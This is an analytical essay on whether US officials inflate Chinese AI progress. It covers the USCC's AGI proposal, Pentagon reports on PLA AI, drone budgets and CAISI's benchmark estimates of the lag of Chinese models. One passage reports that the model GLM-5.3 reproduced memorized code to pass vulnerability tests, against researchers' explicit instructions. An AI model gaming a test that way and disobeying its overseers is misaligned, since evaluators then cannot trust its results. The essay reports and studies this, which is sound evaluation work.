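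The commission's findings on Chinese AI do not support a race to AGI. It judged that China was advancing rapidly but with "mixed success" in the key areas of AI competition. It found that the United States and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips, that the United States led in total computing power and AI models, and that each country had some advantages in data. When the commission wrote that the two countries were "neck-and-neck", it was referring to a whole group of technologies that included batteries and quantum communications.

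The full report's chapter on technology contains more evidence. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* cites the report's count of 575,258 Chinese research articles against 359,415 American ones, and of more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes that Chinese universities had started since 2018. The commission also described Chinese plans for autonomous weapons and faster military decisions. This shows that China had a large AI research system and wanted to use it, but a country could do the same with no interest in AGI, as most countries with AI strategies do.

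Critics who searched the report, which runs to almost 800 pages, found AGI mentioned only in the recommendations. They also found technical mistakes. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". Almost anyone who worked with language models would have caught these errors, which suggests that no such person had checked the draft, even though the report's main proposal was to build the most advanced AI in the world. The errors do not show that the commission was wrong about the technology's importance.

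The claim that "China is racing towards AGI" came from an interview that Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, gave to Reuters. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies and could have expected work from a large government AI programme. However, he had one of twelve votes, and another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said that he had proposed the idea for the programme.

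Kuiken explained to Axios (2025) that he had told his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. The commission may have had evidence it could not publish, since it had received classified briefings and could put what it learned into a secret annex. But Kuiken argued that the United States should act without waiting for secret evidence, and he did not appeal to any in making his case.

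The assumption of surprise has some merit. Intelligence agencies do miss things, and if AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage, waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. But the assumption justifies the same programme whether China is one year behind or ten, and no finding about China could count against it. The Air Force reasoned similarly in 1960, when it took the failure to find Soviet missile sites as a sign that nobody had looked hard enough.

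### DeepSeek and the case for the commission

In January 2025, two months after the report appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step and came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and coding. The release made Kuiken's warning about surprises look more credible. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told Chinese interviewers in 2023 and 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI, so at least one capable Chinese laboratory was trying to build it while the commission was at work.

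The commission could have quoted Liang's statements, which were public before it finished its research in October 2024. They would have made its recommendation more credible but would not have shown a national race. A Chinese hedge fund that Liang had co-founded paid for DeepSeek, so his statements were evidence of a company's ambition rather than of a government programme. Several American companies had announced the same goal years earlier, and few people took that as proof that the US government was running a Manhattan Project.

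The Chinese government's stated goal was less dramatic. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth 1 trillion yuan. That is a large industrial target, but it is weak evidence about China's intentions for AGI. However, the plan was seven years old when the USCC reported, and most governments had changed their minds about AI since then. The public evidence in late 2024 did not settle whether China was pursuing AGI.

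Helberg's statement to Reuters went beyond that evidence and was threat inflation. The report is harder to classify, because the commission never wrote that China was close to AGI. It described China as behind in most areas of AI, then recommended an emergency programme and left readers to infer why the situation was an emergency.

Not all of the other commissioners based their case on Chinese capability. When asked whether people could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks and said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Many people would agree, but his preference only matters if one of the two governments will have controllable AGI fairly soon, which was the claim that needed evidence.

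### What became of the recommendation

In February 2025 Axios reported that the commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers and officials, while Congress was busy with the reconciliation bill. Kuiken, asked how the AGI project would work, said the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch." Congress does not appear to have created or funded such a project by late 2026, but its defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. This is a way to study the question before deciding whether to fund it.

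The nearest thing to a Manhattan Project was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the original project. He ordered the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train AI models on the data, and use the models to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The next month the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

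The two plans share a slogan, a sense of rivalry and a role for AI companies, but their aims differ. The USCC wanted the government to acquire AGI, whereas the Genesis Mission is meant to make scientists more productive, not to achieve AGI. The order also did not provide the broad new contracting powers or dedicated funding that the USCC had requested, because only Congress can do that.

Genesis more likely grew out of an earlier Energy Department proposal. In July 2024, four months before the USCC reported, the department proposed Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, which, like Genesis, would have used its laboratories' data and supercomputers to build AI models for science. Senators introduced a bill that month to authorize $2.4 billion a year for it. The USCC may have helped to make the Manhattan Project comparison respectable in Washington, but Leopold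 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already used it in a widely read series of essays in June 2024. Without a document that connects the order to the commission, one can say only that the USCC was one of several advocates of something on that scale.

### The missing steps

To make a complete argument for its request, either commission would have had to show how far China had progressed in AI, explain what the United States could lose, identify work that would prevent the loss, and calculate what that work would cost.

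| | NSCAI, 2021 | USCC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China's position | A peer in many areas, able to overtake within a decade | Behind in chips, computing power and models |
| Reason to act | American research is losing people and federal support | China may advance without warning |
| Proposed work | Research grants, institutes, fellowships and shared computing | Contracts with companies and priority for supplies |
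| Cost | $40 billion a year, civilian and defence | Not given |

The NSCAI described its proposed work much better. A reader who doubted that China would overtake the United States could still see what a new research institute would do, and Congress could pay for ten institutes instead of thirty. The NSCAI was weaker at connecting the work to the cost. It reached its total of $32 billion by repeated doubling, so Congress had no way to judge what would be lost by spending $10 billion instead.

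The USCC's argument failed at an earlier step, the link between its own estimate and its reason to act. If the United States led in models, chips and computing power, the obvious question was what would keep it ahead, and private companies were already investing heavily. The commission did not explain what a government project would add, or why AGI should come before the export controls it also wanted to strengthen. It named no sum, so it did not have to defend one, but the appropriations committees had nothing to vote on.

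The USCC could have asked for better evidence before recommending a Manhattan Project for AGI. Another of its ten key recommendations was that intelligence agencies report within 180 days on how well they could detect Chinese preparations for war, including changes in oil stockpiles. A similar report on Chinese work towards AGI would have cost very little compared with a Manhattan Project, but none of the ten recommendations asked for one.

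## Chinese military AI and the Pentagon's budget requests

The USCC proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI without showing how much AI China's armed forces were using. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, must report to Congress on those forces every year. Its 2025 report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, came out just before Christmas that year and mostly covers 2024.

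In the executive summary, the department states that China "continues to accelerate its development of military technology", including military AI, but it gives no rate and names no system. More than fifty pages later, its analysts assess the AI features that Chinese arms makers were advertising and call them either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks. Both statements can be true, because a country can speed up from a low base. But a member of Congress who reads only the summary will get a more alarming picture than the analysts' evidence supports.

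### What the Pentagon saw

Much of that evidence came from the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. Exhibitors showed a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to direct "loyal wingmen", drones that fly alongside a piloted aircraft. They also showed truck-mounted drone launchers and aircraft fitted to release swarms. Several Chinese manufacturers said their unmanned systems used AI to navigate and coordinate with one another. The Pentagon's analysts noted that people generally still had to program fixed targets in advance, fly the machines remotely or give them extensive instructions.

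Companies go to air shows to sell their products, so the analysts were right to write that the products "claim to include" AI. They were less exact elsewhere, and the report's statements about military AI differ a good deal in what they establish.

| What the department wrote | Type of statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state have used AI to scout networks, deceive people and refine commands | Observation | How much AI helped them, and how many worked for the PLA |
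| Chinese industry is delivering AI capabilities to the PLA | Observation | Which systems, how many, and to which units |
| AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises | Observation | How much the machines did without human control |
| Commercial AI will probably improve the PLA's cyber operations | Inference | When, and by how much |
| Ties with civilian laboratories give the PLA an opportunity to use private breakthroughs | Inference | Whether the PLA has taken it |
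| The PLA wants to integrate AI fully into its forces | Aim | Whether it can, since it is still working out the doctrine |

DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) gave the most attention to the report's passage on large language models. The Pentagon wrote that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American models in 2024. It said such models could help an army write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor propaganda. It linked the companies to the army through China's policy of military-civil fusion, and listed the channels as conferences, research funding, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks.

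Those channels make it likely that some commercial AI reaches the PLA, but they don't show how much of it soldiers use. The American case is easier to check. In the same month, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini to millions of its staff, and DefenseScoop reported mixed reviews. In its passage on Chinese language models, the department names no comparable system in the PLA.

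The department also reported that Chinese developers were short of the advanced chips used to train and run large models, and that they were trying to get around export controls. DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Huawei had used shell companies to get about two million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The shortage matters most for large models. A drone that only has to recognize a ship can use a much smaller chip, so export controls are a poor guide to how good Chinese drones are.

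### The intelligence agencies' view

In the March 2026 edition of the American intelligence agencies' yearly threat assessment, ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates those agencies, called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and wrote that China aimed to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. Few people would dispute that China is the most capable competitor. The aim ODNI describes resembles the target in China's 2017 AI plan.

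ODNI based its view that China was spreading AI widely on the country's many skilled people, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. All four apply to the whole economy, and ODNI named no PLA system in its section on AI. It reported that AI had influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, but did not say which armies had used it. Those conflicts presumably include the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, in which the PLA has not fought.

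The agencies had been more specific in 2025. They judged that the PLA probably planned to use language models to produce fake news, imitate people and support networks for attacks, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the new edition gave AI more strategic importance but did not discuss disinformation. The agencies may have lost confidence in the earlier judgment, or their leaders may have wanted to focus on other subjects.

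The concern about disinformation came partly from a complaint by Chinese military researchers. In its 2024 report, quoted by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon wrote that these researchers thought the PLA had too few people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing foreign content. The Pentagon called generative AI a "potential" solution. That inference is reasonable, since translation and imitation are among the things language models do best. But the evidence for it was a weakness the PLA had in 2024, which readers could easily mistake for a strength.

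The Department of War wrote that China expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. According to ODNI, Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. These statements are compatible, since China can aim to be ready for a war without having decided to start one. Someone who quotes only the department to support a budget request can make the readiness goal sound like a planned date for war.

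### Counting contracts

Outsiders can check some of this against purchase records. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET, identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned arms companies had published in 2020. The paper sorted the contracts by intended use. The main uses were analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair, information warfare, and helping unmanned vehicles to navigate and recognize targets.

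Fedasiuk and his colleagues estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. They extrapolated the figure because published contracts cover only part of what the PLA buys. It falls within the range of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion that Acharya and Arnold gave for Chinese defence research on AI in 2018, but this is only weak support, since one estimate covers purchases and the other research, and both come from CSET.

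The Chinese figure is close to the roughly $1.8 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI in fiscal year 2025. This suggests that the two armed forces spend amounts of the same order, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the Chinese one covers equipment, while the American one depends on which programmes the Pentagon chose to label as AI.

The PLA does not publish its most secret purchases, which may include its most advanced weapons, so contract counts miss them. A contract also doesn't show whether the supplier delivered the equipment, whether it worked, or whether anyone learned to use it. Labels can inflate the count, because a supplier has every reason to call ordinary software "intelligent" when the buyer's leaders are asking for intelligent systems. IDA's analysts had the same problem with Chinese research projects.

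A newer CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), analysed more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were still among the biggest winners, but many private companies and civilian universities also won contracts. These awards are better evidence for the Pentagon's claim that the PLA draws on civilian AI than a list of conferences and industrial parks. The difference between the 343 contracts and the 2,800 notices does not show that Chinese purchases grew eightfold, because the newer study covers a longer period and the two teams collected their records differently.

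### Complaints from inside the PLA

Chinese military writers are often less impressed by the PLA's progress than American officials are. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. The experts worried that the PLA lacked good military data, adequate sensors and networks, and proper ways to test AI systems. Many also doubted that commanders could trust a system whose reasoning they could not follow.

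The data problem arises partly because China last fought a major war in 1979 and so has few recordings of real combat for training AI to recognize an enemy ship or a jammed radio signal. Exercises and simulations can fill some of the gap if they are realistic. The Department of War reported that the PLA was making its training more realistic and was studying both sides of the war in Ukraine for lessons about AI and unmanned systems.

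These complaints call for the same caution as boasts. A researcher who writes that the PLA has too little data may be hoping for money to collect it, much as Soviet cyberneticians made grand promises to get computers. Still, an officer has little to gain from inventing a weakness that his superiors can check. Bresnick's articles also predate the recent progress in language models, and some of the problems they describe may have eased.

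Corruption is another reason to doubt Chinese claims. In March 2024 He Weidong, then a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the PLA, complained of poor equipment and false reports to the leadership. The authorities reportedly detained him a year later. The Department of War links corrupt procurement to failures such as missile silo lids that did not work properly. If China's own commanders receive false reports about silo lids, they may well receive false reports about software, which is harder to inspect. Foreign analysts who rely on published contracts and accounts of exercises could then overestimate the PLA for the same reason its leaders do.

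People who have encountered the PLA directly can judge how well its crews handle a ship or aircraft, which contracts do not show. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, drew on interviews with military operators and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines, Taiwan and elsewhere. Such witnesses are less likely to know which decisions a machine made, and the armed forces they serve in have their own budgets to defend.

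### Whether secrecy hides the real programme

Michael Swaine, then at the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued in *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* (2022) that American officials and analysts often exaggerate both what the PLA can do and what China intends to do with it. The paper covers the PLA as a whole and predates the current interest in language models, so it cannot establish how good Chinese military AI is.

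His criticism does fit a passage in the preface to the 2025 report, where the Department of War argues that as China grows richer, its military power will logically grow towards a force that can operate worldwide, and that this agrees with Beijing's ambition to have a "world-class" military by 2049. But a military can be "world-class" in quality and still stay close to home. The department acknowledges in the same preface that China's military currently focuses on the chain of islands from Japan to the Malay Peninsula.

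Defenders of the high estimates reply that China hides its most important programmes, and they can point to a serious American underestimate. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile of nuclear warheads, then in the low 200s, to double within a decade. According to the Department of War, the stockpile was in the low 600s by the end of 2024, so it would have been badly wrong to dismiss the 2020 forecast as threat inflation.

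The nuclear case shows that the Pentagon can underestimate Chinese forces, but not that it is underestimating Chinese military AI. Missile silos are large, and in 2021 independent researchers found new fields of them in commercial satellite photographs, so outsiders could check the official account. They cannot check for a targeting program this way. Secrecy therefore makes every estimate of Chinese military AI less certain, including the low ones, but anyone arguing that China has a particular hidden capability still needs evidence of it.

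By this standard, most of what the Pentagon wrote about Chinese military AI in 2025 was not threat inflation. Its analysts distinguished advertised capabilities from actual performance and reported the chip shortage. The sentence in the executive summary overstates the evidence, but only mildly compared with Schlesinger's letter on Soviet cybernetics or Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI.

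### Replicator and its reason

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon calls such systems "attritable", meaning that commanders can accept losing them. Hicks said the programme would help to overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass", by which she meant its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

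Hicks proposed American autonomous systems as an answer to the size of China's forces, and Chinese AI was not part of her reason. The case for Replicator would have been much the same if the PLA had owned no AI. The number of Chinese ships is far easier to verify than the quality of Chinese software. Replicator is therefore good evidence that rivalry with China helped shape an American AI programme, but it is almost no evidence that an estimate of Chinese AI did.

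The budget requests for Replicator were small by Pentagon standards. The department asked for $500 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. Press reports put deliveries by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds, well short of the thousands Hicks had promised. The Pentagon then folded the programme into the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

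In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set up seven priority projects, including one on using AI in drone swarms. He presented military AI as a race in which moving too slowly was more dangerous than deploying imperfect systems. Such a strategy guides officials' budget requests but doesn't provide money.

### From $225.9 million to $53.6 billion

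For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for DAWG, which had received $225.9 million for 2026. Taken at face value, the request would increase the group's budget about 237-fold in one year. Fox News reported the increase under the headline *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones*.

Most of that apparent growth probably comes from a change in what the budget line covers. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new request brought together "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, operations, maintenance and training. The 2026 figure was for one small office, while the armed services paid for their own drones from other accounts. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money. Spread evenly over five years, the request comes to less than $11 billion a year, although officials wanted the option of spending it in two years.

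Two other comparisons give a better idea of the increase. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems across the department, about a quarter of the new DAWG request. Edwards (2026), in *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon*, reports that the 2027 request for drones and defences against them was more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level, which implies about $25 billion for 2026. The categories differ, so neither ratio is exact, but the real increase seems to have been three- or fourfold, which is still very large without the 237 figure.

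Most of the reported reasons for the request concerned wars already under way. Fox News described cheap drones overwhelming costly defences in Ukraine and the Middle East, and a "math problem" in which defenders fire expensive interceptors at much cheaper targets. Benjamin Jensen, an analyst at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that drones costing $100,000 were destroying radars worth millions. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, expected to use DAWG's resources against drug traffickers.

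Much of this explanation comes from journalists and an outside analyst, so it is weaker evidence of the Pentagon's motives than the Pentagon's own justification documents would be. Planners surely also considered a war over Taiwan when they chose which kinds of drones to buy. But the lessons from Ukraine and Iran are based on weapons that hit real targets, and those lessons alone could have justified buying cheap drones. ODNI likewise drew the main lessons about autonomous weapons in its threat assessment from Ukraine, where each side was countering the other's new methods within weeks.

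The timing is also evidence against a simple link between alarm about China and the size of the request. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the December report departed from the language of recent editions and emphasized President Trump's efforts to stabilize relations with China. In the preface, the Department of War wrote that relations were stronger than they had been in many years. Four months later, the administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence, 42% more than the year before. If officials had written the report mainly to prepare Congress for that request, they would probably have used a harsher tone.

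### What Congress did with the request

McDougall (2026) reported in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* that three of the four House and Senate committees that handle defence money and policy had marked up the proposal by August. A committee marks up a bill by amending it and voting on it, and several more steps remain before the bill can become law.

The Senate Appropriations Committee justified its bill partly by the threat from China and other rivals. It also wrote that American operations in 2026 had shown that stocks of munitions were low, and that the armed forces had been slow to apply "lessons from modern battlefields" to their training and doctrine. The committee listed drones and defences against them among its priorities, but did not link either to any estimate of Chinese AI.

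The Senate Appropriations Committee objected more to how the administration wanted to pay. Its summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, says that nearly $69 billion the administration had requested as one-time mandatory spending would instead come from the annual defence bill. The senators argued that one-time funding could not sustain progress in areas such as drones. This objection is sensible even for someone who supports every drone in the request, because a company that builds a drone factory needs orders for many years.

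In late November 2026 neither the annual defence bill nor the reconciliation bill had passed, so the government was still spending at about the previous year's rate, which for DAWG was $225.9 million. The administration had requested $53.6 billion, but that request does not show that fear of China or the war in Ukraine had already increased DAWG's funding.

### Speed of fielding

Some advocates of military AI consider comparisons of Chinese and American models irrelevant. An article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that the military that adopts AI fastest will win the AI race, regardless of who has the best model. On this view, an army that uses a mediocre model in every unit could beat one that has an excellent model but is still waiting for approval to use it.

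The war in Ukraine supports part of this argument. When both sides change their methods every few weeks, an army that takes years to buy new software will struggle, however good the software is. China's factories can also make small drones in huge numbers, and ODNI expects China to try to keep the United States dependent on Chinese unmanned aircraft. An American official could reasonably worry about Chinese production without believing that Chinese AI was ahead.

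If speed of fielding decides the outcome, the narrowing gap between Chinese and American language models is poor evidence for a drone budget, although official estimates are commonly used this way. Advocates would need to know how many PLA units have autonomous systems, how often they train with them, and how quickly they replace those that fail. The Pentagon has published the least evidence on these points, and contract notices give only a partial picture of how many units have the systems.

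A military can field drones quickly without making them autonomous. Fox News reported that coordinating large numbers of drones without human control remained a technical challenge for the United States, particularly where an enemy can disrupt communications. The Pentagon found much the same weakness in the Chinese systems at Zhuhai. Both countries can buy thousands of drones before they solve this problem, in which case a count of drones would overstate how advanced either country's military AI is.

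## How many months Chinese AI models are behind

Anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese language models, unlike China's military AI, which outsiders have to guess at from contract notices and air shows. Analysts usually report the test results as a frontier lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival's model that performs equally well. In 2026, published estimates of the Chinese lag ranged from a few weeks to nine months, and two estimates for the same model could differ by half a year.

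The most detailed official estimate is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised Washington in January 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, evaluated V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own test results as showing a gap of only about two months.

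### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) covering cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Some consist of exam questions with short answers, while others require many steps. In PortBench, for example, the model has to rewrite a working software tool in a different programming language.

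CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, because some of the tests are much harder than others and a plain average of the nine percentages would mean little. The method treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. A statistical fit estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. The model's chance of success depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

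In CAISI's formula, a model's odds of succeeding at a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal *e* raised to the power of the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so a given gap in ability produces the same ratio of odds on every task.

CAISI reported ability on a scale where 200 points mean a threefold difference in the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, defines the scale as a tenfold difference for every 400 points, which makes the ratio about 14.

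An odds ratio of 14 matters much more on some tasks than on others. If V4 has a 90% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 99% chance, and few users would notice the difference. If V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has a 61% chance. The ratio applies to individual tasks, not to average test scores. On the cyber test, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and V4 an estimated 32%, an odds ratio of only about 5. The ratio is lower for average scores because any test includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can.

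To convert points into months, CAISI plotted each country's best models by release date and looked for the American model that V4 matched. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, about eight months before V4.

CAISI's score for V4 had a margin of error of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 stood at about 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1,260 in April 2026, the top American score was rising by roughly 55 points a month, so the margin equals only about two weeks of progress. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 matched Opus 4.6, a model from the American company Anthropic that scored 999 on CAISI's scale. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated lag by about six months, which makes it a far larger source of uncertainty than CAISI's margin of error.

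### Where V4 fell behind

V4 came close to the American models on most of the public tests. It did much worse on the cyber test and on the two held-out benchmarks, which models are unlikely to have trained on because the questions are not public.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
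| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
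| SMT (mathematics) | Public | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

CAISI gave equal weight to the five fields and to each test within a field. In this table, cyber security and abstract reasoning had only one test each, while mathematics had three. Counting just these nine tests, the three on which V4 did badly make up half of the total weight. CAISI's estimate of eight months would be a poor guide for someone who wanted a model for mathematics, because they would find almost no gap.

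Contamination is one possible explanation for the pattern. If a test's questions and answers are on the internet, a model may have been trained on them and can then score well without having the skill being tested. The two software tests seem to fit this explanation, since V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public one and 34 points behind on PortBench.

However, GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, has almost the same scores as V4 on both software tests and the cyber test. Either the American model's training was contaminated too, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from middling ones. V4 also did badly on the cyber test even though its questions are public, so V4's results don't divide simply between public and secret tests. Its cyber score is less certain than the others, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest.

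There is evidence of memorization in Chinese models. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, a company that studies AI and cyber attacks. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai launched in August, to find them. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though the researchers had forbidden it.

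Irregular had also seen closed models use memorized code. Contamination therefore raises scores on both sides, and it distorts the estimated lag only if it raises one side's scores more. Irregular's result does not show which side's scores rise more.

DeepSeek could also have made V4 look better without any contamination, by reporting only the tests on which it did best. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published results on 35 benchmarks for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. By Moonshot's own results, K3 was still behind the best American model.

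### Whether the tests favoured American models

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look worst. But it could still have chosen a set that suited American models. CAISI wrote one of the tests, PortBench, and keeps it secret, which protects it from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking whether it favors American models.

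The test settings also affect the scores. CAISI ran V4 on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended, and checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. For the longer tasks, it gave every model the same standard software for using tools and the same limit on how much text it could process. This makes the comparison fair, but a company that adopted V4 would probably adapt the software to it and might get better results. In July, CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on mathematics questions using a prompt from Z.ai, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without that prompt.

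The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It also objected that CAISI showed a widening gap, while an index from the independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. The two findings may be compatible, because if progress is speeding up, a constant lag of eight months produces a growing gap in scores.

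The suspicion about CAISI's motives has some basis. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, it said that President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and that it was helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". By late October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

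But CAISI also published results that favored China. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests for which it compared costs. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests on V4 and reached a similar result. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI placed V4 between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in August and November 2025, which implies a lag of roughly five to eight months. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he was quoting AISI's figures.

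A better argument against CAISI's figure is that Chinese models won a test on new material. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security built web applications with planted flaws, so no model could have trained on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. Five commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI did no better, and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $31.85 per confirmed flaw, compared with $0.81 for DeepSeek's model.

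This result shows that Chinese models can do well on unfamiliar tasks, so contamination can't explain all their success. It is weaker evidence about the overall lag, because the test covered one kind of work inside A Security's own software and included no Anthropic model. Safeguards against hacking may also have held back the American models. CAISI has switched off these safeguards for its own cyber tests since July.

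On balance, eight months was a reasonable estimate of V4's lag on difficult and unfamiliar work, but it was too long for mathematics and exam-style science. CAISI could have made this difference clearer by publishing a separate lag for each field.

### CAISI's tests since May 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI did not give the lag in months this time, but the release dates imply about six months overall and a little over four months for cyber.

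Changes in the tests, rather than Chinese progress, probably account for some of the quick fall from eight months to six. CAISI's July list no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had been 33 points behind GPT-5.5. There was no sign of improvement on PortBench, the held-out software test, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 44%, with margins of error of about 5 points each. The two models were also within about 2 points of each other on every public test of software, science and mathematics. GLM-5.2 did better on the cyber test, with 39% against V4's estimated 32%. Dropping ARC-AGI-2 weakens the charge that CAISI is biased, since an agency that wanted to make China look weak would have kept it.

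Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's own software test, GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the British and American institutes' joint test of its hacking ability. One part of the test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious possible result was for a model to run code of its own choosing on the target. K3 never did this, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

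In the other part, K3 had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models. The network had no defenders, so even a complete attack does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

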